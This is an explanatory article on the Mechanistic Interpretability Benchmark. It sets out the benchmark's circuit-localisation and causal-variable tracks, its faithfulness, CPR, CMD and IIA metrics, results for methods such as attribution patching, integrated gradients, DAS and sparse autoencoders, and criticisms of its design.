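Each track has its own public leaderboard. Mueller and colleagues intend the leaderboards to encourage better methods and to help people who just want to choose a tool. Since some methods are too slow for the larger models, incomplete entries are allowed, and visitors can filter the results by model and task. Without this filter, a method that ran only on easy combinations could have a misleadingly good average.

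### Narrower benchmarks

MIB borrowed from several earlier benchmarks for interpretability methods. RAVEL, which Jing Huang, Geiger, Mor Geva and two colleagues published in 2024, compared ways of separating facts about the same thing. Through RAVEL, MIB includes work by Geva, a Tel Aviv University researcher who did not co-author MIB. CausalGym, from Stanford, compared intervention methods on linguistic tasks.

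InterpBench, which inspired MIB's fifth model, contains small transformers whose circuits are known with certainty, but its tasks are simple because people had to design the circuits. SAEBench, which Nanda co-wrote, compares sparse autoencoders only with one another, so it can't show whether a different kind of method would do better. AxBench, whose authors include Geiger and Huang, tests how well methods steer a model's output and compares sparse autoencoders with simpler techniques.

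Mueller and colleagues knew of no earlier large-scale benchmark for methods that find circuits. For methods that find causal variables, MIB mainly added breadth. It covers more kinds of task than RAVEL or CausalGym and more kinds of method than SAEBench.

### Objections to the design

The benchmark uses small models and simple tasks. Even Llama, with 8 billion parameters, is far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. Each task has a short answer that is either right or wrong, which makes scoring easy but leaves out long chains of reasoning, open-ended writing and the deceptive behaviour that worries many safety researchers. Mueller and colleagues say that any selection would be incomplete in such a fast-moving field, and that they intend to extend the benchmark.

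Using much larger models would also have narrowed the comparison by ruling out some methods altogether. Testing every connection by activation patching took so long that the authors did it only in the smallest models, and they left out any method that needed more than a week. Another method ran out of memory on the larger models in the benchmark even when it processed one example at a time.

A public ranking can encourage hill-climbing, which means improving a method's score on one test without making the method better in general. The benchmark's main protections against this are its unfamiliar tasks and private test set. They work well against methods that depend on particular names or questions. They work less well against methods tailored to the tasks themselves, because anyone can study the same kinds of sentence in the public data, and only new tasks would reveal the tailoring.

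Another weakness of the causal variable track is that it assumes the model uses something like the algorithm the researchers have in mind, which for addition is the school method of carrying the one. But Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov had argued in another 2025 paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". If they are right, a low score may mean that the model has no carry variable to find. The MIB paper acknowledges that its hypothesised algorithms may not exist in the models in exactly that form.

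MIB measures whether a method finds the right place in a model, but not whether finding it is useful. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark a claim about what matters to a field, and they defend theirs by pointing out that many safety techniques begin by locating something in a model. That is a reason to care about localisation, but it doesn't show that a higher score leads to a safer or more reliable model. They also presented MIB at the 2025 workshop on Actionable Interpretability, but this is weak evidence that it is useful, since four of the workshop's seven organisers had co-written the MIB paper.

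Other benchmarks are closer to practical use. AxBench measures how well methods control what a model writes. In 2024, Geva and four co-authors published a test of knowledge editing that checks whether changing a fact stored in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. Neither can replace MIB, because a method may succeed at editing or steering without correctly explaining how the model worked beforehand.

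## Controlled comparison of methods that locate circuits

For MIB's circuit track, Mueller and colleagues ran ten methods and variants on the benchmark's tasks and scored the resulting circuits the same way.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

A researcher first represents the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks. Each component can read what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, so the graph has connections, called edges, from earlier nodes to later ones. Patching an edge changes what one node receives from another, while the remaining nodes still receive the original value.

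Most methods then follow the same steps:

1. Score every connection by how much it seems to matter for the task.
2. Keep the top-scoring connections, up to a fixed share such as 1%. These form the circuit.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the counterfactual sentence.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer.

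In the Mary-and-John task, the third step replaces the activations outside the circuit with activations from a sentence whose right answer is John, so the rest of the model pushes the output toward "John". If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit carries enough information to determine the answer.

The highest-scoring connections don't always form an unbroken path from input to output. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark's code removes any parts left unconnected. Researchers can avoid the problem with a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the best-scoring connection that touches the circuit so far. Mueller and colleagues needed this search for only one of their methods.

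### The faithfulness ratio

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. MIB's output measure, *m*, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's right answer, so here it is Mary's minus John's. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a full model *N* is:

f = (m(*C*) − m(∅)) / (m(*N*) − m(∅))

The term m(*N*) is the difference in the untouched model. The term m(∅) is the difference after the researcher patches everything, which leaves an empty circuit and makes the model behave as it does on the counterfactual sentence. The term m(*C*) is the difference when only the circuit keeps its original activations. Suppose *m* is 3 in the full model, −3 with everything patched and 1.5 with only the circuit intact. Then f is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75, so the circuit recovers three-quarters of the drop in *m* caused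 by patching the whole model.

A ratio of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a ratio of 1 means it prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Kevin Wang and colleagues had used the difference between m(*N*) and m(*C*), but Mueller and colleagues chose the ratio because 0 and 1 mean the same thing on every task.

The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if the circuit leaves out an attention head that lowers the score of whichever name is the right answer. In the full model, this head lowers the score of "Mary". When the circuit leaves it out, its activation comes from the counterfactual sentence, so it lowers the score of "John" instead. The model then prefers "Mary" more strongly than it normally would.

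### Two aims and two scores

Whether an f above 1 is good depends on the researcher's aim. Some researchers look for the parts that help a model do a task, so they count a circuit without the obstructive head as a success. Others want every part that affects the answer, including those that make it worse, and would consider the same circuit incomplete. Both groups called their measure faithfulness, and some studies searched for circuits with one aim and scored them against the other.

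Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid and give each its own score. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher values are better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, with zero being the best score.

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

Here *k* is the share of the model's connections in the circuit. Scoring a method at many values of *k* avoids having to choose a cutoff for how important a connection must be, so two methods can't appear different merely because their inventors chose different cutoffs.

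In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% and apply the trapezoidal rule. The rule treats the curve between two measured sizes as a straight line, so each stretch adds its width times the average of f at its two ends. Two invented methods, measured at only four sizes, show how the rule works.

| Share of connections | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
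| f for method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| f for method B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The three stretches have widths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. For method A, the average heights are 0.4, 0.9 and 1, so its CPR is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.90. For method B, they are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so its CPR is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.40.

CMD uses the distances from 1. Method A's distances at the four sizes are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, so its CMD is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.10. Method B's are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so its CMD is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.50. B does better than A on CPR but worse on CMD, where lower is better. At half the connections, B's circuit prefers the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, which raises both its CPR and its CMD.

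CPR and CMD add up to 1 and contain the same information unless a circuit family goes above 1, which method A's never does. MIB also builds separate circuits for each score. For CPR, it keeps the connections with the highest scores, which tend to help the model. For CMD, it keeps those with the largest absolute scores, so it also includes connections that hinder the model.

### What counts as a small circuit

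Some methods choose connections, some choose whole components, and some choose single neurons in a component's output. To compare their sizes, Mueller and colleagues convert everything into a weighted edge count:

|*C*| = Σ |*N*ᵤ ∩ *N*꜀| / |*N*ᵤ|, summed over every connection (*u*, *v*) in the circuit

*N*ᵤ is the set of neurons in the component *u* where the edge starts, and *N*꜀ is the set of all neurons in the circuit. Suppose an attention head has 100 outgoing edges and 768 output neurons. Including the whole head counts as 100 edges, while including 192 of its neurons, a quarter of them, counts as 25. Dividing the total by the number of possible edges gives the circuit's share of the model.

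MIB's spacing of circuit sizes strongly affects the scores. Six of the ten circuits contain 5% of the connections or less, but their sizes are so close together that they account for only about 7% of the weight. The circuit with half of all connections accounts for 40%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, criticise CPR for this because it may hardly reward a method that does well with small circuits. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, make the same criticism of both scores, writing that nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by the time a circuit contains half the model. Small circuits also matter because they are the only ones a person could hope to study part by part.

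Arora and colleagues also object that f has no upper limit, so a huge value at one circuit size can hide poor values at others. An f of 1 already matches the full model, yet their own method later averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard. The leaderboard limits this effect with a second average, which first maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. A CPR of 3.2 then counts as 0.96 and a CPR of 1 as 0.73.

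### The methods and what they cost

The direct way to score a connection is to patch it and record how far *m* falls. This is exact activation patching.

Attribution patching saves the separate run for every connection by predicting the fall. It multiplies the change in the activation by a slope:

score(*u* → *v*) = (*a*ᵤ − *a*′ᵤ) × ∂m/∂*a*ᵥ

Here *a*ᵤ is the output of component *u* on the original sentence, and *a*′ᵤ its output on the counterfactual. The slope ∂m/∂*a*ᵥ measures how *m* responds to a tiny change in the input of component *v*. If an activation is a single number that would drop from 3 to 1, and the slope is 0.5, the predicted fall in *m* is 1.

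The prediction can fail because the slope describes the effect of a tiny change in the activation, and patching makes a large one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which *m* is flat near the original activation but falls steeply further away. The slope is then close to zero, so attribution patching misses a connection that matters.

Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the two inputs. If the slopes at five points are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, plain attribution patching uses only the 0 at the original sentence and predicts no effect. Integrated gradients use the average, 0.5, so the same drop from 3 to 1 gives a predicted fall of 1.

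MIB tests two versions of integrated gradients, each with five points. One blends the input vectors of the two sentences and lets the model compute everything else, so it needs about five runs. The other blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, which takes about 160 runs for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1. Relevance patching, a newer alternative, replaces the slope with a different backward signal and needs only one backward run, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching worked well as a substitute for integrated gradients on MIB's Llama tasks.

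Both kinds of attribution can score nodes as well as edges. Mueller and colleagues scored the individual neurons of each node, because even one whole node would be too big for the smallest circuits.

Information flow routes, a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, uses neither counterfactuals nor interventions. It treats a connection as important if the output vector of one component closely resembles the input vector of the next, on the theory that the first supplied much of the second's input. The scores of all the connections into a node add up to 1, so they can't be compared across nodes, which is why this is the method that needed the greedy search.

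The last approach learns a mask over connections, as Nicola De Cao and colleagues had done for neurons. The mask is trained to keep as few connections on as possible while leaving the model's predictions the same. Mueller and colleagues used uniform gradient sampling, a method by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson that, unlike the other methods compared, tests many connections together.

| Method | Cost | Combinations of model and task tested, out of 11 |
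|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | One run per connection | 3 |
| Attribution patching | A small, fixed number of runs | 11 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | Five steps | 11 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | Five steps per layer | 11 |
| Information flow routes | No patched runs or gradients | 11 |
| Learned mask | Training, with heavy use of memory | 3 |

For plain attribution patching, the team also tried replacing activations with each component's average activation, or with a constant vector trained to do as little damage as possible, instead of with counterfactual activations. They used these alternatives only to find circuits. The final test always patched in counterfactual activations.

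### Results

The table gives scores from the published paper. The table's last column gives AUROC for the tiny transformer with a known circuit, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen, indirect objects | CMD, Llama, arithmetic | CMD, Llama, challenging ARC | CPR, GPT-2, indirect objects | AUROC, known circuit |
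|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution, trained constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Edges, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
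| Edges, integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Random circuits score 0.75 on CMD rather than 1 because of the trapezoidal rule. Their f stays near 0 up to half the connections and has to reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. The area under the straight line between those two points is 0.25, and Arora and colleagues point out that any method gets this area regardless of how good its circuits are.

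The best methods do very well compared with that baseline. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, edge attribution with integrated gradients has a CMD of 0.03, so its circuits behave almost exactly like the full model at nearly all the circuit sizes that count toward the score. Information flow routes scores 0.42 on the same task. The April 2025 preprint gave it 0.28, and several other figures also changed before publication.

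Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients on inputs performs best on average for both CMD and CPR. The evidence is strong for CPR, where integrated gradients beats plain edge attribution on all 11 combinations of model and task and averages 1.56 against 0.93. For CMD, where lower is better, it averages 0.068 against 0.075, but this advantage comes entirely from Qwen on indirect objects. Plain attribution is slightly better over the other ten combinations. A researcher who wants a circuit that behaves like the model would therefore gain little from integrated gradients on most of these tasks.

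The paper's abstract also puts learned masks among the best methods, but the evidence comes from three task-model combinations and the tiny transformer. The mask's CMD was 0.03 on two of the three combinations, but 0.20 on the colour questions with Qwen, where plain attribution scored 0.07. Its CPR stayed close to 1 throughout, as intended, because the mask is trained to preserve the model's behaviour rather than exceed it.

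One result casts doubt on CPR for the hardest task, the challenging science questions. Integrated gradients on inputs had a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set but 0.31 on the private one, barely above random, even though each set has 586 questions of the same kind and the method's CMD was 0.22 on both.

### Exact patching and other surprises

Exact activation patching did not consistently outperform attribution patching, even though it measures the effects that attribution patching estimates. On the indirect object identification task, it had the best CMD and CPR in GPT-2, but its CMD in Qwen was 0.49, far worse than that of any form of edge attribution.

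On the transformer with a known circuit, it scored 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from random scores. In 72% of comparisons, it ranked a connection outside the circuit above one inside. This doesn't look like just noise, because reversing the ranking would have given 0.72.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching takes so long that they ran it on fewer examples than the other methods. It also measures each connection separately, and the effect of patching many connections together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

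Later work gives some support to the first explanation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for changes in the slope, which brings the estimates closer to exact patching. On one task in GPT-2, the corrected method identified 83% of the five most important heads, up from 70%. It also beat both plain attribution and integrated gradients on CPR and CMD in five of the six MIB settings tested, and the main exception was Gemma, not Qwen. Better estimates should have made the circuits worse if accurate estimates of separate effects were the problem.

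Circuits made of nodes also did poorly. Even with integrated gradients, their CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 was 0.27, against 0.03 for edges. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the fact that including a node adds all its outgoing connections to the circuit, whether the task needs them or not. On the colour questions, however, node attribution with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of all the methods for both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), which contradicts their statement that node-level circuits do poorly on every metric. Its CMD on the same questions is about 0.3, so these circuits help the model choose the right letter but don't behave much like the model.

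The paper also describes information flow routes as significantly better than random circuits. The method was better on eight of the 11 combinations of task and model, but its CMD was worse than random on the other three, which include indirect objects with Gemma and with Llama. These results suggest that resemblance between vectors, which the method relies on, is an unreliable guide to what a model uses.

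### Does the test favour some methods?

The final evaluation patches in counterfactual activations, and the best methods use the same kind of patching to find their circuits. Edge attribution had a lower CMD with counterfactual activations than with average activations on all 11 combinations. Counterfactuals may reveal the circuit better, or the CMD may be lower only because the method and the evaluation use the same kind of patching.

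Mueller and colleagues expected this result. They acknowledge that counterfactual patching more closely resembles the test, but add that it also isolates the exact difference between the two sentences, which is what the task is about. The known circuit offers a partial check, because AUROC compares a ranking with a list of true connections and involves no patching. On this measure counterfactual activations lose their advantage, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for average activations and 0.77 for trained constants. Integrated gradients on inputs, the overall winner, scores 0.71, the same as information flow routes. These are small differences in one tiny model, but they don't support the idea that counterfactuals find circuits closer to the true one.

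Counterfactual patching can also miss parts that are critical for a task but don't differ within a pair of prompts, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns. The sentences about Mary and John both end in "gave an apple to", so any component that predicts that a name should come next has roughly the same activation in both. Patching it has almost no effect, and a circuit can leave it out with almost no loss of faithfulness. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on LessWrong, gives the extreme case of a part whose output is the same on every example. Leaving that part out of a circuit doesn't change the score if the researcher patches in activations from other examples, but can ruin the score if the researcher sets the part to zero.

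Critics argue that average activations can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself and can remove variation that it depends on, so there may be no neutral choice. MIB's scores compare how well methods explain the difference between two inputs, which is only part of what the model needs to produce the answer.

Mueller and colleagues concede that no choice of *m* is perfect and that the measure, like the counterfactual, helps define the task. They used the difference between logits, which Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had recommended based on earlier experiments.

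### Connections that depend on each other

All the methods except the learned mask score connections or nodes one at a time, which can badly misjudge their importance when a model has backups. In the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 Small has a group of attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and a second group that takes over when a researcher disables the first. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks the bottle, but the second would have broken it anyway.

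When they patched each group alone, the backup heads appeared far more important than the main heads, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14. They then repeated the measurement while holding other components fixed at their normal values, so that nothing could compensate. The order reversed, with effects of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. A method that scores parts separately could therefore rank the backup heads above the main ones and still produce a circuit with a good f, since either group can supply the name.

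Researchers can't test every set of components, since even 20 components form more than a million sets. Mueller and colleagues accept that separate scores may not predict joint effects, but they reply that the learned mask considers many connections at once and still didn't come first. This is fair evidence about one mask on three combinations but weaker evidence about masks in general, and Arora and colleagues later took first place on the leaderboard with a method that also learns a mask.

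### One model with a known answer

In the four ordinary language models, a high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour under MIB's test, but not that it is complete, or contains everything the model uses for the task. Some researchers have tried to measure completeness by removing the circuit and testing what is left. Mueller and colleagues find this unconvincing because removing only part of a circuit can be enough to ruin the model's performance. They therefore included the transformer with a known circuit, and they acknowledge that they have no automatic measure of completeness for the other models.

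Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how much the intact model depends on a circuit by patching the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. They then apply the same patch to other tasks and subtract the average damage, because a circuit whose removal disrupts every task may consist of general-purpose parts. MIB has no equivalent of either measure, so a method could do well on it by finding components that the model needs for nearly any task.

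The known circuit is also unusual. It is a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit, based on InterpBench, in a model with only 24 attention heads. Models that learn from ordinary text may spread a task over many more parts, with backups and obstructive heads that nobody planned. Recovering the planted circuit is a useful check, but a method's score there may not predict how well it does on Llama. Integrated gradients on activations, for example, was the best method on the known circuit, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its CMD of 0.37 on the challenging science questions was about twice that of plain attribution.

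Belinkov co-wrote the papers behind both versions of integrated gradients. The formula for f comes from the second paper, which he wrote with Samuel Marks, Mueller, David Bau and others. Outside groups have since rerun these methods, and several report better ones of their own, so the benchmark hasn't prevented others from competing with its makers' methods.

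## Controlled comparison of methods that locate causal variables

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what those parts represent. In MIB's second track, researchers write down a small algorithm the model might be using. They then test whether something inside the model plays the same role as one of the algorithm's variables, such as the carry in addition.

The track applies the same test to tools from both communities. Its scoring relies on interchange interventions, which came from NLP, and the tools tested include sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Anthropic did much to popularize. Atticus Geiger, a lead author of MIB, has an interest in the result because distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that ranked first, is largely his work.

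### Matching an algorithm to a network

The track is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. The algorithm can leave out most of what the network does, as long as this holds for the variables it includes.

For addition, Mueller and colleagues tested the method that children learn at school:

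1. Read the tens digit and the units digit of each number.
2. Add the units digits. If they come to ten or more, set the carry to 1, and otherwise to 0.
3. Write the last digit of that sum as the units digit of the answer.
4. Add the two tens digits and the carry to get the rest of the answer.

The paper's main text sets the carry only when the units digits sum to more than ten, which would make 27 + 63 equal 80. The appendix has the correct rule.

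Suppose the base input is 17 + 25. The units digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47, where the units digits sum to 7 and the carry is 0. If a researcher runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to 0, its value on the counterfactual, the algorithm outputs 32.

The researcher then does the same to the language model. While the model processes 30 + 47, the researcher saves the features that supposedly represent the carry, then substitutes them for the corresponding features while the model processes 17 + 25. If the features do represent the carry, the model should also answer 32. Correct addition wouldn't produce that answer, because 17 + 25 is 42. Any other answer would suggest that the features represent something else.

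| What the replaced features represent | Model's answer to 17 + 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 42 |
| The carry alone | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

One match proves little, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and count how often the two outputs agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = share of pairs (*b*, *c*) for which *A*(*b*; *X* ← *X*(*c*)) = *N*(*b*; Π ← Π(*c*))

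Here *A* is the algorithm, *N* is the network, *b* is the base input and *c* is the counterfactual. *X* is the causal variable and Π is the set of features matched to it. The arrows mean that the researcher replaces the variable, or the features, with their values on the counterfactual.

The choice of pairs affects what a score means. For addition, half of MIB's pairs are random. The other half keep the tens digits and change the carry, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Forcing the carry to 0 in 17 + 75 gives 82, but so does copying the whole answer from 11 + 71. Pairs like this show that the features affect the answer, but only the random pairs can distinguish the carry from the answer. If the counterfactual were 20 + 12, a method that copied the whole answer would produce 32 instead of 82 and fail.

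These proportions also give two rough baselines. An intervention that never changed the answer would be right on about 25% of pairs, since half of the random pairs require no change. If all the special pairs work like the example, copying the whole answer would be right on about 50%.

### Dividing an activation vector into features

A model might not store the carry in one neuron, or in any set of neurons that represents nothing else. The track therefore compares featurizers, which are ways of dividing an activation vector into features. After applying a featurizer, the researcher replaces some of the features with their counterfactual values, converts the result back into an activation vector, and lets the model continue from there.

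A vector of two numbers shows why the conversion matters. Suppose the sum of the numbers represents the carry, and their difference represents something unrelated. The vector is (3, 1) on the base input and (1, 1) on the counterfactual. Replacing the first number with its counterfactual value gives (1, 1), which has the right sum but the wrong difference. Replacing the second number changes nothing. A featurizer that converts the vector into its sum and difference lets the researcher set the sum to 2, keep the difference at 2, and convert the result back to (2, 0).

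Mueller and colleagues compared five approaches:

- **Whole vector.** This baseline replaces the entire activation vector, so it can't separate one variable from others in the same place.
- **Single dimensions.** The vector stays as it is, and a learned mask chooses which of its numbers to replace. The mask starts with adjustable values between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes each towards one end or the other.
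- **Principal components.** A standard statistical method finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a mask chooses among those directions.
- **SAE features.** The team used existing collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and again trained a mask to choose the features.
- **DAS.** This method has no separate choosing step. It starts with a fixed number of random directions at right angles to one another and adjusts them until replacing the vector's values along them has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

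Like DAS, all the masks learn from the algorithm's predictions, but a mask can only choose from existing features, while DAS can create features to suit the variable. DAS used 16 directions for the carry, but half of the vector's dimensions for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The score doesn't reward a method for using fewer dimensions.

For most tasks, the researchers tried a few positions in the text at each layer and kept the best one. They reported the mean score over all layers and the score of the best layer. A variable may exist only in a model's middle layers, which lowers the mean even if a method isolates it perfectly there. The best layer's score avoids this problem, but picking the highest of many scores favours lucky results.

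### How the five approaches scored

The multiple-choice algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. In the counterfactual question, the options are K, M, R and T, and the second is correct. If the researcher replaces only the position with its counterfactual value, the model should answer B, the second letter in the base question. If the researcher replaces the letter instead, the model should answer M. A method therefore has to separate two variables that usually change together.

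The table gives IIA as a percentage for some of the variables, with the mean over layers first and the best layer's score in brackets. The figures come from the published paper.

| Method | Position, colour questions, Gemma | Position, colour questions, Llama | Letter, colour questions, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Country, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 95 (97) | 56 (69) | 54 (65) | 57 (67) |
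| Single dimensions with mask | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 84 (99) | 42 (56) | 47 (58) | 53 (65) |
| Principal components with mask | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 57 (96) | 39 (56) | 37 (56) | 47 (53) |
| SAE features with mask | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 73 (90) | 42 (56) | 38 (55) | 49 (56) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 61 (100) | 27 (34) | 35 (45) | 49 (57) |

DAS has the highest mean for all 18 combinations of variable and model scored by IIA. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, since only DAS builds its features for the specific variable. The lead of DAS over single dimensions suggests that variables often lie along directions that mix many neurons, as in the sum and difference example.

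A perfect score can mean little, as the whole-vector baseline shows. It reaches 100% for the letter in Gemma because, late in the model, the vector at the last position contains little except the answer. Replacing that vector therefore brings over the counterfactual's letter, as the test requires. The answer's position is harder to locate, and DAS beats the whole vector on it by 16 points at the best layer.

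The locations of the variables in the model further support the two-step algorithm. In Gemma's middle layers, information about the correct position moves from the option's letter to the last word of the prompt. The variable for the letter matches features at that word only in later layers, as expected if the model first finds the position and then looks up the letter.

The evidence for a carry is much weaker. DAS scores 69% at Gemma's best layer and 65% at Llama's, compared with about 50% for copying the answer. Mueller and colleagues see "only faint signs of success" in both models. In their findings from the 2025 competition, Arad and colleagues report much lower DAS scores for Gemma, with a mean of 31 and a best-layer score of 35, close to the score for doing nothing. Their figures for Llama match the published ones.

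Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may have no carry variable, which would fit evidence from Yaniv Nikankin and others that language models add by combining many rules of thumb. Or the models may have one in a form that none of the five approaches can isolate. Geiger and others had found such a form in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks represent the symbol at each position by a particular order of magnitude rather than a direction, and the researchers called the resulting layers an "onion". The test therefore can't show whether a poor score is due to the proposed algorithm or the featurizer.

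Half of RAVEL's questions about cities are about the fact that the researcher changes, and half are about another fact. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 50%. DAS averages 75% for a city's continent in Gemma but only 57% for its country, so it separates some facts much better than others.

The indirect object task needs a different score, because its algorithm predicts a number. Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that stop the model from repeating the giver's name. The heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where it stood. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula for how strongly the model prefers the right name:

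preference = 0.069 + 2.018 × position signal + 0.687 × name signal

Each signal is normally 1 and becomes −1 when a researcher reverses it. Reversing the position should lower the preference by about 4.0, and reversing the name by about 1.4. DAS again did best, with mean squared errors of 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the two signals can be separated, but the evidence is stronger for the position than for the name. A squared error of 2.08 means that predictions for the name typically miss by about 1.4, as much as the whole effect of reversing it. Some of this error may come from the formula, since real sentences vary around any average.

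### The finding on sparse autoencoders

The result that drew most attention to this track is the abstract's claim that SAE features are no better than neurons, by which Mueller and colleagues mean single dimensions of a vector. The second and fourth rows of the table give the relevant comparison, because both methods use the same kind of mask. Of the 16 combinations of variable and model with SAE results, single dimensions have a higher mean in 15 and tie with SAE features in one, the carry in Gemma.

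The exceptions are small. Mueller and colleagues name one on the project's website, the continent variable in Gemma. In the published figures, SAE features win there only at the best layer, by 72 to 71, and their lead for the language variable is equally narrow. Their scores also vary a lot. They reach 99% for the letter in Llama, but for the position of the answer, even their best layer scores lower than replacing the whole vector, in both models and on both kinds of question.

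SAEs have a higher mean than the whole vector in 15 of the 16 combinations and tie in the other. They also have a higher mean than principal components in 11. This suggests that SAEs do isolate something, but they don't isolate these variables better than the model's own neurons, even though people train SAEs because neurons respond to several unrelated things.

DAS learns its directions from the variable that the test measures, so comparing it with SAEs is arguably unfair. That explains why SAEs do worse than DAS, but not why they do worse than individual neurons. The neurons weren't trained to represent the answer's position either, and the algorithm was used in the same way to learn the mask for neurons and for SAE features.

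A better defence of SAEs is that researchers build them to find features that nobody had thought to look for, while DAS requires a hypothesis at the start. MIB contains only variables that researchers named in advance, so it can't measure how useful an SAE is for discovery. Mueller and colleagues question SAEs only as featurizers for known variables.

The way the team used SAEs may also have worsened the SAEs' results. An SAE reconstructs an activation imperfectly, so after each intervention the team added back whatever the SAE had missed on the base input. If that remainder contains some of the information about a variable, that information keeps its original value and counteracts the intervention. An SAE also has far more features than the vector has dimensions, so the mask has more choices to learn from the same examples. This could matter for the colour questions, which had about 100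 examples, but it is a less convincing explanation for addition, where training used 30,000.

Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who had helped write MIB, found in an EMNLP paper that SAEs work well for another purpose, steering, if researchers choose the right features. Steering means pushing a model's output towards a concept. Researchers usually chose features by the text that activates them. Arad and colleagues argued for choosing them by their effect on the output, since a feature that responds to a concept may do little to produce it in the output.

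*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) supports that distinction, pointing out that researchers usually find features by observation but then use them in interventions. Suppose one feature is active on French text and another makes the model reply in French. If the two are nearly always active together, observation can't show which one produces the reply. Two accounts of how the output depends on the features can fit every natural prompt equally well and still predict different results when a researcher changes one feature alone.

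*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) separates these questions in a toy model whose true features are known. One type of SAE found directions that matched the true features with a precision of 1.00. But an SAE can contain the right direction and fail to activate it when the feature is present, so the paper tests each match by switching the learned feature off. If the match is right, the corresponding output should fall sharply and the others should barely change.

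Poor feature selection doesn't explain MIB's result, however, because the benchmark's masks already choose SAE features by the effects of interventions. Steering only requires the output to move in the desired direction, while MIB requires a researcher to replace one variable exactly and leave everything else unchanged. A feature that is good enough for steering may therefore be too imprecise for MIB.

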